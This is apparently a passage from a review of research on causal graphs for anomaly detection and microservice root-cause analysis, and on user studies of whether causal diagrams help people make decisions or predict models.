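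CGT had the highest F1 on all three datasets, but its lead on ASD and SMD was only 0.4 points. On SMD, the masked branch alone scored the same as USAD. CGT's lead in finding the right variables was larger. Ranking by surprise is a fairer comparison than clamping, which the paper reports only for CGT even though it would also work on the other detectors.

The labels are a more serious problem. In ASD, experts marked the variables that looked most anomalous. These usually include the effects of a fault but may not include its source. If a failing pump disturbs three other sensors and experts mark all four variables, a method that ranks the pump first and correctly treats the rest as side effects would find only one of the four. A method can therefore score lower for separating causes from effects, which is the main reason to use a causal graph here.

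The researchers also changed the graph and measured F1 again:

| Graph | ASD | SMD | SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From PCMCI | 96.2 | 95.3 | 83.9 |
| A quarter of the links removed | 91.1 | 89.8 | 80.1 |
| Half of the links removed | 88.5 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Every possible link | 91.8 | 79.8 | 65.6 |

Removing links made the detector worse, so the links carry useful information. The results for the full graph are harder to interpret because CGT with every link did worse than all eight other detectors on SMD and SWaT, which suggests that CGT itself performs poorly with many inputs. Other networks may not need a causal graph to avoid this problem. The researchers didn't try a random graph with the same number of links, and they didn't measure how any of these changes affected the search for the faulty variable.

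### Random graphs and random alarms

In *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both random graphs and random alarms. Their detector is an autoencoder, which scores each stretch of data by its reconstruction error. They add a second score for how far each variable is from the value predicted from its parents in a Granger-causality graph.

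Many papers in this field use point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for a whole fault if it flags any moment of it. A detector that flags 5% of steps at random has a 99.4% chance of getting full credit for a fault that lasts 100 steps. On MSL, a set of spacecraft data, random scores had a point-adjusted F1 of 0.874, compared with 0.857 for the causal detector. Khosravinia and colleagues mention "segment-level adjustment" in a heading but don't describe it, so it is unclear whether their F1 scores benefit from something similar.

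On a simulated system of 20 variables, the graph raised the detector's F1 from 0.775 to 0.993. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues replaced every true link with a false one, the detector kept about 60% of that gain. They point out that the second score only needs some parents to predict from, even false ones. On a chain of five variables, the detector kept only 15% of the gain with false links. The variables in the larger system may carry more overlapping information, which would let a wrong parent stand in for the right one.

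The graph helped with faults that broke the relation between a variable and its parents but left the variable's own values within their normal range. A detector that checks each variable separately would miss these faults.

On real data, the researchers used a version of the ROC area that averages over different tolerances for the timing of a fault. By this measure, the ordinary autoencoder beat the causal one on MSL, 0.679 to 0.652, and the two almost tied on the other two datasets. The causal version did better where the graph was more stable. On SMAP, one of those two datasets, it scored 0.022 higher than the ordinary one on the series whose links reappeared most often when the researchers re-estimated the graph from half the data, and 0.029 lower on the rest. This evidence comes from 50 series and is fairly weak, but it suggests that engineers could use stability to decide when to trust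 a learned graph.

### Finding the source of a software failure

Software engineers can create faults deliberately, so they know the source in advance. In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) created faults in three demonstration systems made up of many small services: Online Boutique (12 services), Sock Shop (15) and Train Ticket (64). They overloaded processors, leaked memory, stressed disks, delayed network traffic and dropped packets, creating each type of fault in five different services. They then compared 21 ways of finding the service responsible.

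Their score is the chance that the faulty service is in a method's top k suspects, averaged over k from 1 to 5. A method that ranks the faulty service third scores 0.6, because it succeeds for k = 3, 4 and 5. The table shows each method's average score over the five kinds of fault.

| Method | Use of a graph | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
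| PC and PageRank | Learns one graph of all metrics | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| MicroCause | Learns one graph with PCMCI | 0.43 | 0.38 | Too slow |
| CausalRCA | Learns a weighted graph with a GNN | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| RCD | Learns small graphs of some metrics at a time | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| CIRCA | Compares each metric with its parents | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| NSigma | None | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
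| BARO | None | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The two best methods don't use a graph. NSigma measures how many standard deviations each metric moved after the failure, and BARO does much the same with medians, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Both take about a hundredth of a second. Pham and colleagues designed BARO themselves, but NSigma did almost as well.

CIRCA and NSigma provide the closest comparison between using a graph and not using one. Both look for the metric that changed most, but CIRCA first adjusts for the value predicted from the metric's parents in the graph. This adjustment didn't improve the results on any of the three systems. But CIRCA was at a disadvantage, because Pham and colleagues gave it a graph learned by the PC algorithm instead of the kind it was designed for, which is based on engineers' knowledge. Both methods also need the failure's start time as an input.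 When that time was one minute late, both scored below random choice on Train Ticket, while BARO still scored 0.82.

Errors in the learned graphs probably explain some of the poor results. On simulated data, no discovery method had an F1 above 0.54 for the arrows, and PCMCI's was between 0.04 and 0.22. In one simulation with 100 true links, PCMCI's graph contained nearly 1,000 errors. A stricter filter, like the one Khosravinia and colleagues used, would have removed many of those errors.

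How well a method works also depends on the kind of fault. An overloaded processor shows up as a large jump in one metric, so looking for the largest jump works well. In one set of simulations with ten variables, Pham and colleagues instead changed how a variable responded to its parents. There RCD scored 0.89, while BARO scored 0.22, below the 0.30 expected by chance. This agrees with Zhang, Huang and colleagues' finding that a graph helps with faults that change relations between variables. Because the faults in this benchmark were introduced deliberately, it doesn't show how often real software fails in this way.

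### Everyday decisions with a causal diagram

These tests don't involve people, because a program reads the graph and names the suspected fault. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether people make better choices when they can see a causal diagram. They ran four online experiments and analyzed data from 1,718, 582, 887 and 585 people.

In the first experiment, participants advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college. They could recommend a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct. Some participants also saw a diagram of the causes of body weight, and others read the same information as text. In the second experiment, participants answered a question about how a man with type 2 diabetes could control his blood sugar when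 eating dinner out. The third experiment used both questions again, and the fourth used new ones about retirement savings and the risk of diabetes.

| Question | Participants | Correct without causal information (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | General public | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Weight, repeated | General public | 89.1 | 77.4 |
| Managing diabetes | Without diabetes | 69.9 | 86.6 |
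| Managing diabetes, repeated | No experience of diabetes | 66.9 | 86.6 |
| Managing diabetes | With type 2 diabetes | 61.5 | 50.0 |
| Retirement savings | General public | 70.3 | 58.0 |
| Risk of diabetes | No experience of diabetes | 68.9 | 66.1 |

The first five rows compare showing people a diagram with giving them no information, and the last two combine diagrams and text. The diagram made people worse at a familiar problem (weight) and better at an unfamiliar one (diabetes), and both results held up in repeat experiments. With the diagram, the share of people who felt very confident also fell from 83% to 70% for weight and rose from 42% to 69% for diabetes.

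The benefit for unfamiliar problems is less certain than the table's middle rows suggest. In the fourth experiment, people without experience of diabetes did worse with text (56.8%) and slightly better with a diagram (74.7%), but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The result for people with diabetes in the second experiment comes from only 23 people and wasn't significant either.

The answers to the weight question suggest how the diagram may have misled people. The diagram showed physical activity as a cause of weight and social life as an indirect cause. With the diagram, the share who recommended a short weekly walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share who recommended avoiding friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. Both answers follow an arrow in the diagram, but a short weekly walk is too little exercise to make much difference. A diagram that shows which factors affect an outcome,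 but not by how much, can make a weak option look better.

People could read the diagrams. When one showed which switches speed up an imaginary conveyor belt, 92% chose correctly. People with experience spent as long on the questions as people without it, so they probably weren't ignoring the diagrams. Zheng and colleagues think people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. The mechanism was still unknown, and in *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) looked for it by collecting people's written accounts of their decisions.

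### Simpler diagrams

The diagrams in these experiments contained more information than each decision required. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested smaller ones in *Less is more*. In the first of five experiments, 263 people answered questions about weight with a complex diagram, a small diagram that showed only the relevant causes, or no diagram. A second experiment extended the comparison to 12 topics, including health, money and social issues.

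People made better decisions with small diagrams than with complex ones or no information. Highlighting the relevant path in a complex diagram also helped, but adding even a little irrelevant information to a small one made decisions worse. People were poor judges of what information they needed, and those who asked for the most complex information made worse decisions.

This is encouraging for designers who want to show people part of a learned graph, but the small diagrams contained only the paths that led to the intended answer, so whoever drew them had to know the answer already. An engineer who faces an unexplained alarm at the water plant has a graph of 533 links and doesn't yet know which of them matter. A program could show only the links around the most suspicious variable, but if it picks the wrong one, the small diagram will leave out the links the engineer needs.

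### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

A person who reads a network's graph often wants to predict what the network will do, which is a different task from choosing a diet. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with simple models that estimate apartment prices. Some participants saw how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its inputs and estimates. Those who saw the weights were better at predicting the estimates of a model with few features. But people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a concern for Russo and Toni's plan to have experts correct a learned graph, because the experts would need to notice what is wrong with it.

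In *CausalXRL*, the closest experiment with a learned causal graph, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) trained a program to play a simple strategy game, recorded its matches, and learned a graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another. The graph describes the program's behaviour after training and doesn't constrain it.

Eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in a match. Each answered one question with the graph and a different one without it. Without the graph, they could see SHAP values and look back at earlier moments of the match. All eight were right with the graph, and four were right without it. If the graph made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about one time in eight. The researchers present the study as exploratory. The players also needed some help reading the graph. One thought two negative arrows between the same pair of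 units were a contradiction, until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off.

A search found no user studies in which people worked with the graph of a causally constrained GNN. The results of the experiments on everyday decisions may not carry over to such graphs, because the diagrams in those experiments followed standard advice on health and money and the researchers treated them as correct, whereas a learned graph may contain many false arrows. People new to a subject gained most from a correct diagram, but they may also be the least able to spot a false arrow. The prior beliefs that got in the way for experienced people might keep them from being misled by one. The experienced people in these studies were mostly members of the public who had made such decisions before, so the results may not apply to trained engineers or doctors.

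Researchers could test the effect of false arrows directly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict a simulated AI's decisions from heatmaps that overlap the part of the data that determines those decisions by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The same design would work for graphs with known shares of false arrows.
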